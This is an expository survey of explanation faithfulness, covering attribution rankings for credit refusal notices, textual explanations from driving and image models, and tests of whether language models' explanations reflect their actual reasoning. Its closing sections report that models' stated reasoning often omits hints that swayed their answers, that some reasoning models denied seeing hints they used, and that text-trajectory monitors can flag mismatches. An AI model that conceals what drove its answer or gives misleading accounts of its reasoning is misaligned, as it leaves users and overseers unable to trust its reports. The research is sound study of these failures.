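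Caraker and colleagues prove that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. The work is a preprint by independent researchers. They measured each feature's average importance over many inputs, so the 68% is not the share of applicants who would get a different notice.

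They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting a tie between features that the average cannot separate. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data, but is less suitable for a refusal notice, because the law concerns the model that made the decision, not the other 24. The lender could solve this by also using the average of the 25 models to make the decision. Grouping the correlated features into one factor, as in the Wells Fargo procedure, also removes the conflict between them, but makes the reason vaguer.

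### Three measures of faithfulness

Shapley values gave income 0.45 and debt 0.25, and LIME gave them 0.5 and 0.3. Researchers have proposed many measures for deciding which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common ones in detail.

Infidelity tests whether the scores predict what happens when the input changes:

infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

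Here s is the model's score, I is a random change to the input, and φ · I is the drop in the score that the attribution φ predicts. A lower infidelity is better. In the loan example, replacing income alone lowers the refusal score by 0.6, and replacing debt alone lowers it by 0.4. The Shapley values are off by 0.15 each time, which gives an infidelity of 0.0225. LIME's scores are off by 0.1, which gives 0.01, so LIME does better. But if I always replaces both factors, the Shapley values do better, because they predict the drop of 0.7 exactly while LIME's scores predict 0.8. Infidelity can therefore rank the two methods only after someone has chosen which changes to test.

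Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a selected set of features R, such as the reasons named in a notice. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model receives only R. A small drop is good because it means R was nearly enough for the output. Comprehensiveness is the drop when R is removed from the input, and a large drop is good because it means the output depended on R.

Suppose a refusal involves three factors, A, B and C. The score is 1 with all three, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with C alone, 0.6 with A and B, and 0.9 with B and C. The notice has room for one reason, and the lender is choosing between A and C.

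| Named reason | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| C | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

A ranks above C on sufficiency because it has a larger effect on its own, but C ranks higher on comprehensiveness because B and C produce almost the full score without A. Both measures are calculated correctly from the same model.

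Shanklin and colleagues proved with a four-feature example that any two of the three measures can disagree. The model's score on the full input is 20, and the pair of most important features differs across three attributions.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
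| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best by one measure, so a lender could defend any of the three by choosing the measure afterwards.

Attribution methods can agree with one another and still misjudge how much each feature matters. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method on features inside a small language model. In the non-linear setup, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but at no more than about 0.28 with the measured size of each feature's effect.

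Another approach is to test methods where the right answer is known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built networks by hand with simple logic, including one in which the weight of a client's salary depends on whether the client is old or young. With these networks, they found a discrepancy in the implementation of a popular software library. Such tests can expose a faulty method, but when factors act jointly, someone still has to decide which division of the credit counts as right.

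### Choosing a measure for refusal notices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features doesn't. The list could mean that the output depended on these features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. To choose between these claims, Shanklin and colleagues look at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

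For refusal notices, the reference should fairly clearly be a profile just over the approval line. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving, one of the regulator's example methods compares applicants with people who only just passed, and a person trying to qualify needs to know the distance to the threshold. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The choice can change the main reason given in the notice. Suppose an applicant falls short of a barely approved customer by 3 points on debt and 2 on income, but short of an excellent customer by 4 on debt and 6 on income. The main reason is debt in the first comparison and income in the second.

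The law and its purposes do not settle how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, though neither raises them alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between the short history and the high use, so a notice giving the top two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

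This seems to favour measuring what happens when a factor changes, as comprehensiveness does, but that method can miss reasons. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad and the applicant has both, correcting one alone changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley values has to justify why dividing up joint effects should determine what the applicant learns. They propose no alternative, and they argue from the rules without testing real notices or applicants.

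### Would a readable model be better?

Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions is especially strong in lending, because so many of these disputes come from interactions. In an additive model, each factor adds its own amount regardless of the others, which Nair and colleagues say makes the reasons straightforward to find. Each factor's share is the amount it adds for the applicant minus the amount it adds for the reference. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also give the same reasons, because the shares of the named factors and the remaining factors add up to the whole difference. The applicant could also look at the curve for income and see whether a small raise would help, which a single attribution score cannot show.

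Even with a readable model, the lender has to choose a reference, and one correlated factor can still replace another in the reasons given. Caraker and colleagues found the imbalance between correlated factors most extreme for Lasso, a method of fitting short linear formulas, which can use one of two correlated factors and ignore the other. Two readable models could therefore yield different reasons for the same refusal, though each reason would be true of its own model.

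Rudin and Carlson (2019) write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where an occasional mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, one mistake may be too many. They doubt that such decisions ever require a black box, and say that most practitioners never try to build a readable model.

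The main counterarguments predate both of Rudin's articles. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that many of the best classifiers were not readable, and that a method that explains any model lets its users switch to better models later. They also doubted that simple models are always readable, since nobody can follow a linear formula in which hundreds of features matter. Lundberg and Lee argued that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, so insisting on a simple one may reduce accuracy. In lending, the loss of accuracy would partly harm people who would have repaid but whom the simpler model refuses.

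Post-hoc explanations are also useful for debugging, and Rudin's objection hardly affects that use. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain an older type of classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this can remove the headers and test again, so a wrong explanation does little harm beyond wasting some time. A refused applicant has only the notice and cannot test it.

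Lenders have long used scorecards and other simple algorithms, so Madsen and colleagues' point that most firms lack the means to build a custom readable model also applies less to them. The remaining question is how much accuracy a readable credit model would lose. Rudin expects little or no loss on tables of meaningful data, and a lender could check this by training a readable model and a black-box model on its own records.

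## Written explanations from a self-driving controller

A network that writes free-text explanations can give any reason that occurs in its training text, whereas a lender explaining a refusal has to choose from the factors its model scored. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict how a car should move and a second to explain each prediction in a sentence. They compared three versions of the second network, which differ in how closely they tie the sentence to the image regions the first network used.

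### The controller and the text generator

The controller uses the last four frames of a dashboard video and measurements such as the car's speed to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. The researchers trained it on recordings of human drivers, so a good prediction matches what the driver did.

Five convolutional layers turn the frames into a grid of 12 × 20 cells, each described by 64 numbers. An attention mechanism weights the 240 cells, and a recurrent network computes the two predictions from the weighted sum. The training loss is

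loss = Σ_t [(a_t − â_t)² + (c_t − ĉ_t)² + λ_c H(α_t)]

where a_t and c_t are the driver's acceleration and change of course at time t, and â_t and ĉ_t are the predictions. H is the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when the weights are spread over the whole picture and low when they are concentrated on a few cells. A larger λ_c therefore produces a sparser heatmap, at some cost in accuracy. The average error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s² with λ_c = 0, 2.68 with λ_c = 100 and 5.02 with λ_c = 1000.

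The researchers then froze the controller and trained the text generator, a recurrent network that produces a description ("the car stops") followed by a justification ("because the light is red"). The generator receives the controller's two predictions and visual features from the video. Because the controller is frozen, the text cannot affect the driving.

In the strongly aligned version, the generator has no spatial attention of its own and works from the controller's weighted sums. In the weakly aligned version, it computes its own attention weights α^j, and training adds a penalty when they differ from the controller's weights α^c:

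penalty = λ_a Σ_t Σ_i α^c_ti log(α^c_ti / α^j_ti)

Suppose a frame has only three regions, a traffic light, a car and a tree, and the controller's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is about 1.17 if the generator's weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and about 0.03 if they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The third version receives the controller's predictions but has its own attention weights, with no penalty when they differ from the controller's. Kim and colleagues call its output a rationalisation, meaning a justification fitted to a decision after the fact. They call the output of the two aligned versions introspective explanations because it draws on the controller's internal state.

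### Reasons from people who watched the video

All three versions learned from the same sentences, which came from the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X). Crowd workers who knew US driving rules watched 6,984 videos, more than 77 hours in total. They imagined they were driving instructors and wrote what the driver did and why in separate boxes. The workers agreed fairly well. Justifications from two workers for roughly the same stretch of video scored 97 on CIDEr, which rewards shared phrases and gives rare ones more weight, while randomly paired justifications scored 28.

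These workers had never seen the controller and were guessing at the reasons of a human driver they could not question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' sentences are rationalisations and that nobody could collect true explanations of what the controller was doing.

### What the scores measure

The researchers compared the generated justifications with the workers' using three automatic scores. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words, METEOR also accepts synonyms, and CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr. Human judges also rated the text for 250 random stretches of video, and the last two columns show how often at least two of three judges found it correct.

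| Version | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D | Justification correct | Description correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 6.5 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strongly aligned | 7.1 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weakly aligned | 7.3 | 12.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Weak alignment scored highest on every measure, though only slightly on METEOR, but the evidence for it is thin. In the human ratings of justifications, it led rationalisation by five of the 250 stretches, a gap that another random sample could reverse. The automatic scores in the table reflect differences in the controller as well as the explanation method, because both aligned versions used a controller with sparse attention (λ_c = 100), while the rationalising version used one without the entropy penalty. When all three used λ_c = 0, the CIDEr-D scores were 62.0 for rationalisation, 62.2 for strong alignment and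 64.2 for weak alignment.

Even a large lead would have shown only that the sentences were plausible, meaning that they resembled what people write. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that using the controller's state makes the explanations more plausible to people. The judges liked the strongly aligned version's sentences least, although that version is tied most closely to the controller. The researchers suggest that the controller may also attend to places where something important could be, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand, and that this confuses the generator.

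Alignment also restricts only what the generator sees, and the generator still learns its wording from the workers' explanations. Suppose a controller ignores traffic lights and has learned to brake when the car ahead brakes. In most training videos where the car ahead brakes, the light is red, and the workers have written "because the light is red". A strongly aligned generator receives features of the car ahead and a braking prediction, and learns to produce that explanation. Judges would accept it because the light usually is red, even though the controller would drive through a red light if there were no car ahead.

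One could detect this by removing the car ahead from the video and checking whether the prediction and the sentence change. Kim and colleagues did not do this. They suggest that future work keep only the attended regions that change the controller's output. This would address some of the doubts that the film-review case raised about attention weights, but it would not show that the sentence describes those regions correctly.

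### Birds with features they don't have

Earlier work on bird photographs shows how a generator can write an explanation without using even the picture. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) used a classifier that recognised 200 North American species with 84% accuracy. A recurrent network then wrote a sentence from the image features and the predicted species, such as "this is a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak" for a bronzed cowbird. The paper presents these sentences as justifications, which explain why a label fits the visible evidence, rather than accounts of how the classifier reached it.

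Training minimised

loss = −Σ_t log p(w_t+1 | w_0…w_t, I, C) − λ × E[p(C | w̃)]

The first part, the relevance loss, teaches the network to reproduce human descriptions word by word, given the image I and the species C. This makes the sentences fluent and keeps them on the subject of the picture. The second part, the discriminative loss, rewards sentences that identify the species. The network samples a sentence w̃, and a separate text classifier, which doesn't see the picture, estimates the probability of the right species from the sentence alone. If "a black bird" earns 0.05 and "a black bird with a red eye" earns 0.4, training raises the probability of the second sentence eight times as strongly. (The numbers are invented.)

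Both parts can encourage the network to mention a feature that isn't in the picture. If many descriptions of a species mention a red patch, the species label alone makes the words "red patch" likely, and the discriminative reward is just as high whether or not the bird in the picture has one. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the network a picture of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a much more colourful species, it described a red belly and a blue head. The picture still had some influence, because the network described a Baltimore oriole with the same wrong label in colours closer to its own.

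People may not penalise such mistakes much. Two experienced bird watchers ranked five sentences for each of 91 pictures, from best to worst explanation. The full method had the best average rank, 2.78. The second best, 2.92, went to a network that never saw the picture and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species. It mentioned a red spot on the head for every downy woodpecker, including one that had no red spot.

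*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) added a check that the explanation matches the image. The system generates 100 sentences, splits each into phrases such as "red beak", and uses another network to find the matching region of the image for each phrase. A third network, the phrase-critic, scores how well the phrases fit their regions, and the system outputs the best-scoring sentence that is also fluent. The critic learned from pairs of true and altered descriptions, where the alteration might change a yellow belly to a yellow beak. According to the paper's table, the share of sentences in which people found every phrase correct rose from 52% to 62%, though the gain reported in the text is slightly smaller.

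Some mistakes remained, such as a "red beak" on a black-beaked bird that was holding a red fruit. The check also compares the sentence only with the photograph, not with the species classifier, so "a red bird with a black face" would pass even if the classifier recognised cardinals by the feeders in the background.

### Written reasons for a label

Researchers can more easily judge whether a reason is right when the task uses text. In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to a standard set of about 570,000 such pairs. Workers saw the right label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult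 is walking away, empty-handed" are labelled a contradiction, with the explanation that holding a stick uses the hands.

The researchers trained two kinds of system. In the first, a classifier chooses a label and a generator then writes a reason for it, much as in the driving and bird systems. Its accuracy was 84%, the same as without explanations. But the researchers read its explanations for 80 pairs it had labeled correctly and judged only 35% of them correct.

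The second kind reverses the order: one network writes an explanation without choosing a label, and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. The best version of this system had an accuracy of 82%, and 64% of its explanations were correct when it got the label right. Because the second network sees only the explanation, the explanation is faithful to the last step by design, but it doesn't show how the first network arrived at the text. The text may also reflect a label already chosen, because people tend to write "just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "X implies Y" for entailment. A network trained only on such explanations predicted the correct label 97% of the time.

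BLEU did not separate good explanations from bad ones. The predict-first system scored 22.4 although only 35% of its explanations were correct, while a third human explanation scored 22.5 against two others. Camburu and colleagues therefore stopped relying on BLEU, and their result is another reason to distrust small BLEU differences between the driving systems.

A network can learn something about the task from human reasons. A network that sees only the second sentence can often guess the label, because words such as "nobody" are common in contradictions. In the researchers' test, it got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations, so good reasons are much harder to reproduce by such shortcuts. But the training compares each generated sentence with what a person wrote about the same example, never with the network's computation. The generator therefore learns what reason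 people would give for a given input and output, and that reason describes the network only as far as the network decides the way people do.

### Contradictory explanations from one network

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for pairs of explanations from the same network that could not both be true. They used the explain-first system from *e-SNLI* and proceeded as follows:

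1. Record the network's explanation for a pair of sentences.
2. Turn it into an inconsistent statement, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the template for another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give this statement and the first sentence to a reverse network, trained to guess which second sentence would lead to a given explanation.
4. Run the original network on the guessed sentence and check whether it produces one of the inconsistent statements word for word.

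In one example, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the network's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside, and it predicted entailment. When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", its explanation was that snowboarding is not done outside, and it predicted contradiction.

The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, 540 of them distinct. In a sample of 100, 82% of the guessed sentences were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The search probably missed others because it accepted only exact matches. Three earlier searches by hand found no contradictions, so a user reading a few explanations might never notice the problem.

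A contradiction between two explanations does not show which one is wrong about the network, or whether either is. The researchers imagine a network that explains one answer about a photograph of a dog with "there is a dog in the image" and another with "there is no dog in the image". The network may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the network's vision. In the snowboarding case, the label network read only the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding did produce the wrong label.

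The same search could be useful to makers of self-driving cars. Camburu and colleagues suggest replacing "green light" with "red light" in an explanation and looking for a scene that makes the system generate the altered explanation. If the system's explanation for accelerating is that the light is red, either the explanation or the controller is faulty.

### Driving models that write before they plan

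Researchers still use BDD-X, and *X-Blocks* (2026) analysed the language of 16,392 of its explanations. But vision-language-action models have replaced the separate generator. These models take in camera images and text and output text and a planned path. One of them, SimLingo, learns to follow language instructions from simulated alternative futures. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports SimLingo's leading score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test. The score measures how well SimLingo drives and doesn't show whether its text explains the driving.

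*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, trained in stages on a dataset of written causal explanations for driving decisions. Given the scene, its language model first writes a short "chain of causation", such as a decision to slow down for a red light. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a second component, the action expert, then computes the trajectory from the language model's internal values in every layer, including those for the written reason, the images and the car's recent movement. Because the text comes before the action, it can influence the driving, unlike the sentences of 2018, but the action expert could instead rely on the images.

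### Does the text steer the car?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the written reasoning of four models affects their trajectories. They kept the scene the same and deleted the reasoning, replaced it with dots, or changed its decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. Since any change of wording might shift the trajectory a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

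In the newer Alpamayo 1.5, an altered decision moved the trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted much more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different decision (15.7% of the camera effect against 3.3%, averaged over both). Their trajectories seem to depend on having some text in that position, but hardly on its content. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found an even weaker influence in the driving models it tested. As long as the model had the images or the car's recent movement, inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration led to nearly the same trajectory.

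Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text matched the trajectory. When AutoVLA's text mentioned a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. The same was true in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both close to chance. The Alpamayo figures may be too low because the test used only the trajectory's endpoint. For example, a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right still ends up on the right.

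AutoVLA's text agreed with its driving but barely influenced it, while Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its driving but often seemed to disagree with it. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found the same difference between ORION, whose text agreed with its actions without causing them, and Alpamayo 1.5. A model's text and actions can agree because both depend on the same images. A test that only compares the explanation with the action would therefore give a higher score to the model whose explanation has less influence on its driving.

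Removing objects from the video tests whether the written explanation depends on the input. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model's explanation had cited as the reason for its driving decision, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. This is a better result than the one for the bird captions, though the new trajectory did not always follow the new explanation.

### Training for agreement, and using disagreement

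Developers have started to directly reward agreement between a model's reasoning and its actions. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), Alpamayo-R1's training included such a reward, though Manalu and colleagues describe the R1 version they tested as trained without reinforcement learning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo versions before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

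They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can write text that fits the scene and the action while computing the action some other way. The strict test is to change the text and see whether the action follows. If "keep the lane" is replaced with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the images must not override the new text. That is impractical to train on, so they trained a critic to score whether the text fits the scene, its own earlier steps and the action, and used the score as a reward. Their model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes. This is better evidence of faithfulness than its higher consistency scores, because the training had rewarded consistency.

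Disagreement between the text and the trajectory can help identify unsafe driving, even if the text is not a faithful explanation. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because the video did not support them. In one, the stated reason for keeping distance was a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane. For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

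Yu and colleagues therefore propose checking the text against the trajectory while the car is driving. Their best monitor measures the trajectory relative to the lane, so that following a bend doesn't look like a lane change. Its F1 score was between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model made the comparison, while monitors that used raw coordinates scored 0.56 to 0.62. False alarms were common, and the check cannot catch an unsafe trajectory that matches its text.

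## Language models explaining their own answers

A large language model can write its own explanation, whereas the bird and driving systems needed a second network to do so. When someone gives it a patient's record and asks for a diagnosis and a reason, it produces both. Its explanation could be more faithful than a caption from a separate generator, since the same weights compute the answer and the reason. But the model has also learned from human writing what people usually say about age and chest pain, so it can give a good medical reason that played no part in its answer.

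Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help an observer predict what the model will answer next. The explanations helped for all 18 models, but most of the observer's mistakes remained.

### Predicting the model's next answer

The test begins with a patient's description, such as a man in his forties with normal cholesterol, normal blood pressure and a kind of chest pain that doctors don't usually link to the heart. The model under test answers whether he has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then choose a similar patient, who might differ only in age. A second model, the predictor, receives both descriptions and the first answer, and predicts what the model under test will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The model under test then answers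 the question about the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions against that answer.

The predictor has to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is medically wrong. If the explanation names age as the deciding factor, the predictor should expect a different answer when the age changes. Without the explanation, the predictor has to guess which features matter.

Simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

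NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. An NSG of 1 means that the predictor gets every answer right with the explanation, and a negative NSG means that the explanation made its predictions worse.

The result depends on which second patients the researchers choose. If the two inputs are too different, the predictor needs information that the explanation could not be expected to contain. In an example from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill depends on what weight it assigns to the bill, which the explanation does not give. Automatically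 changing one feature can also produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause at 40 or later.

Mayne and colleagues therefore took the second patient from the same dataset and allowed at most two features to differ. They used six data tables (on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving a company and bank marketing) and a set of program-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each contributed 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000.

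### How much the explanations helped

NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows five of the 18 models, with accuracies averaged over five predictors. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model under test | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
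|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations improved steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. The researchers ran Qwen 3 32B repeatedly and estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of only 77.8% for it. Its measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

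An explanation might also help predictors for reasons unrelated to the model's self-knowledge. Without explanations, the predictors expected the answer to change far too often. When it stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. Any sensible text supporting the first answer might have had some of this effect.

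To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations gave a higher NSG for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Qwen 3 models, NSG was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with those of other models.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a sales department would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she was new to the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay for someone of her age and education. For a second employee, who had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they had that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong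 when they had the other model's.

The researchers take this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged access to how they reach their answers. The evidence is statistically solid, but the effect is small. Explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining gave about nine-tenths of the gain. Those explanations may still be accurate rather than merely plausible, because two models may rely on the same features, in which case either one's explanation fits both.

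The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model's confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. But high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% of the time) than low-confidence answers (68%).

### A rule against swerving

In one dilemma in the set, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that keeping the current trajectory "is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also justified continuing by a principle against taking active measures, then swerved after the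 swap.

A reader of either explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly, because the stated rule applies equally to both versions. The sex of the victims seems to have mattered, though neither explanation included it as a reason. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. A firm conclusion about this dilemma would need repeated runs.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. The label is somewhat too strong, because the count can include cases where the predictors were also wrong without the explanation.

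In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and its explanation named the job as the dominant factor. It predicted less for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. Its explanation for the first woman had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both differed, the test cannot show which one changed the prediction.

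The overall pattern doesn't support the idea, suggested by such cases, that models hide their use of sensitive features. The researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature differed between the two people and when it did not. In the income data, the ratio of the two rates was about 1.0 for race, sex and age, so explanations were highly misleading about as often whether or not these features differed. The highest ratio they highlight, 1.83, was for radiation therapy in the breast cancer data. They conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use task-relevant features.

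Explanations may be less useful for predicting answers to moral questions. Average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation described its choice as arbitrary. Testing such an explanation would require asking the model the same question many times.

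### Planted hints

An older kind of test checks directly for unfaithful explanations. Researchers run the model on a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Michael Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach for modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which added text to the models' prompts. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text shifted the models' answers considerably, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention it.

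Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often this reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that the share was low. Some reasoning models have written that they saw no hints in a question while using one.

More recent studies distinguish a model's thinking from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Only the thinking mentioned the hint in 55.4% of the cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, neither did in 11.8%, and both did in the remaining third or so. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking and in none of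 its answers. Those two figures come from a keyword search, so they are approximate. Still, a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether labels affect how language models judge summaries and explain their choices. The models compared two summaries of the same text, one by a language model and one by an older program. They were shown no labels, the correct labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge. The summaries stayed the same, so a judge that relied only on the text would give the same verdict and much the same reasons each time. The labels substantially affected the judges' rankings and explanations. The effect was much weaker when judges first had to write notes quoting the text and then choose using only those notes.

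### How both results can be true

The planted-hint tests and the tests behind the 18 positive results measure different things, so both can be accurate even though their results seem to contradict each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's explanations correctly name the symptoms that decide its diagnoses, and that they raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 out of 100 patients. Someone then adds a note to every record saying that a colleague suspects heart disease. The note changes 20 diagnoses, and no explanation mentions it. The model scores zero on the planted-hint test because it mentioned the hint in none of the 20 cases, but its NSG on the original records is still 0.30.

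Mayne and colleagues describe the planted-hint test as a special case of their own test, in which the only counterfactual input is the same question with the hint added. Their 7,000 pairs vary the ordinary features of patients and employees and contain no such hints. A high average gain therefore gives little assurance about one particular influence, such as a customer's name or a remark from the boss. A planted hint tests one such influence, but a model that omits the hint from its explanation may still describe its use of the other features well. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

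The two sides disagree more seriously about which test will remain useful. Mayne and colleagues argue that frontier models increasingly resist planted hints, so tests based on such hints will soon have nothing to measure. This may be true of the best proprietary models, but the 10,506 influenced cases show that it was not yet true of open-weight models in 2026. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their own test uses tasks on which a model has no obvious incentive to misreport its reasons, and that they don't know whether the results would hold if it had one.

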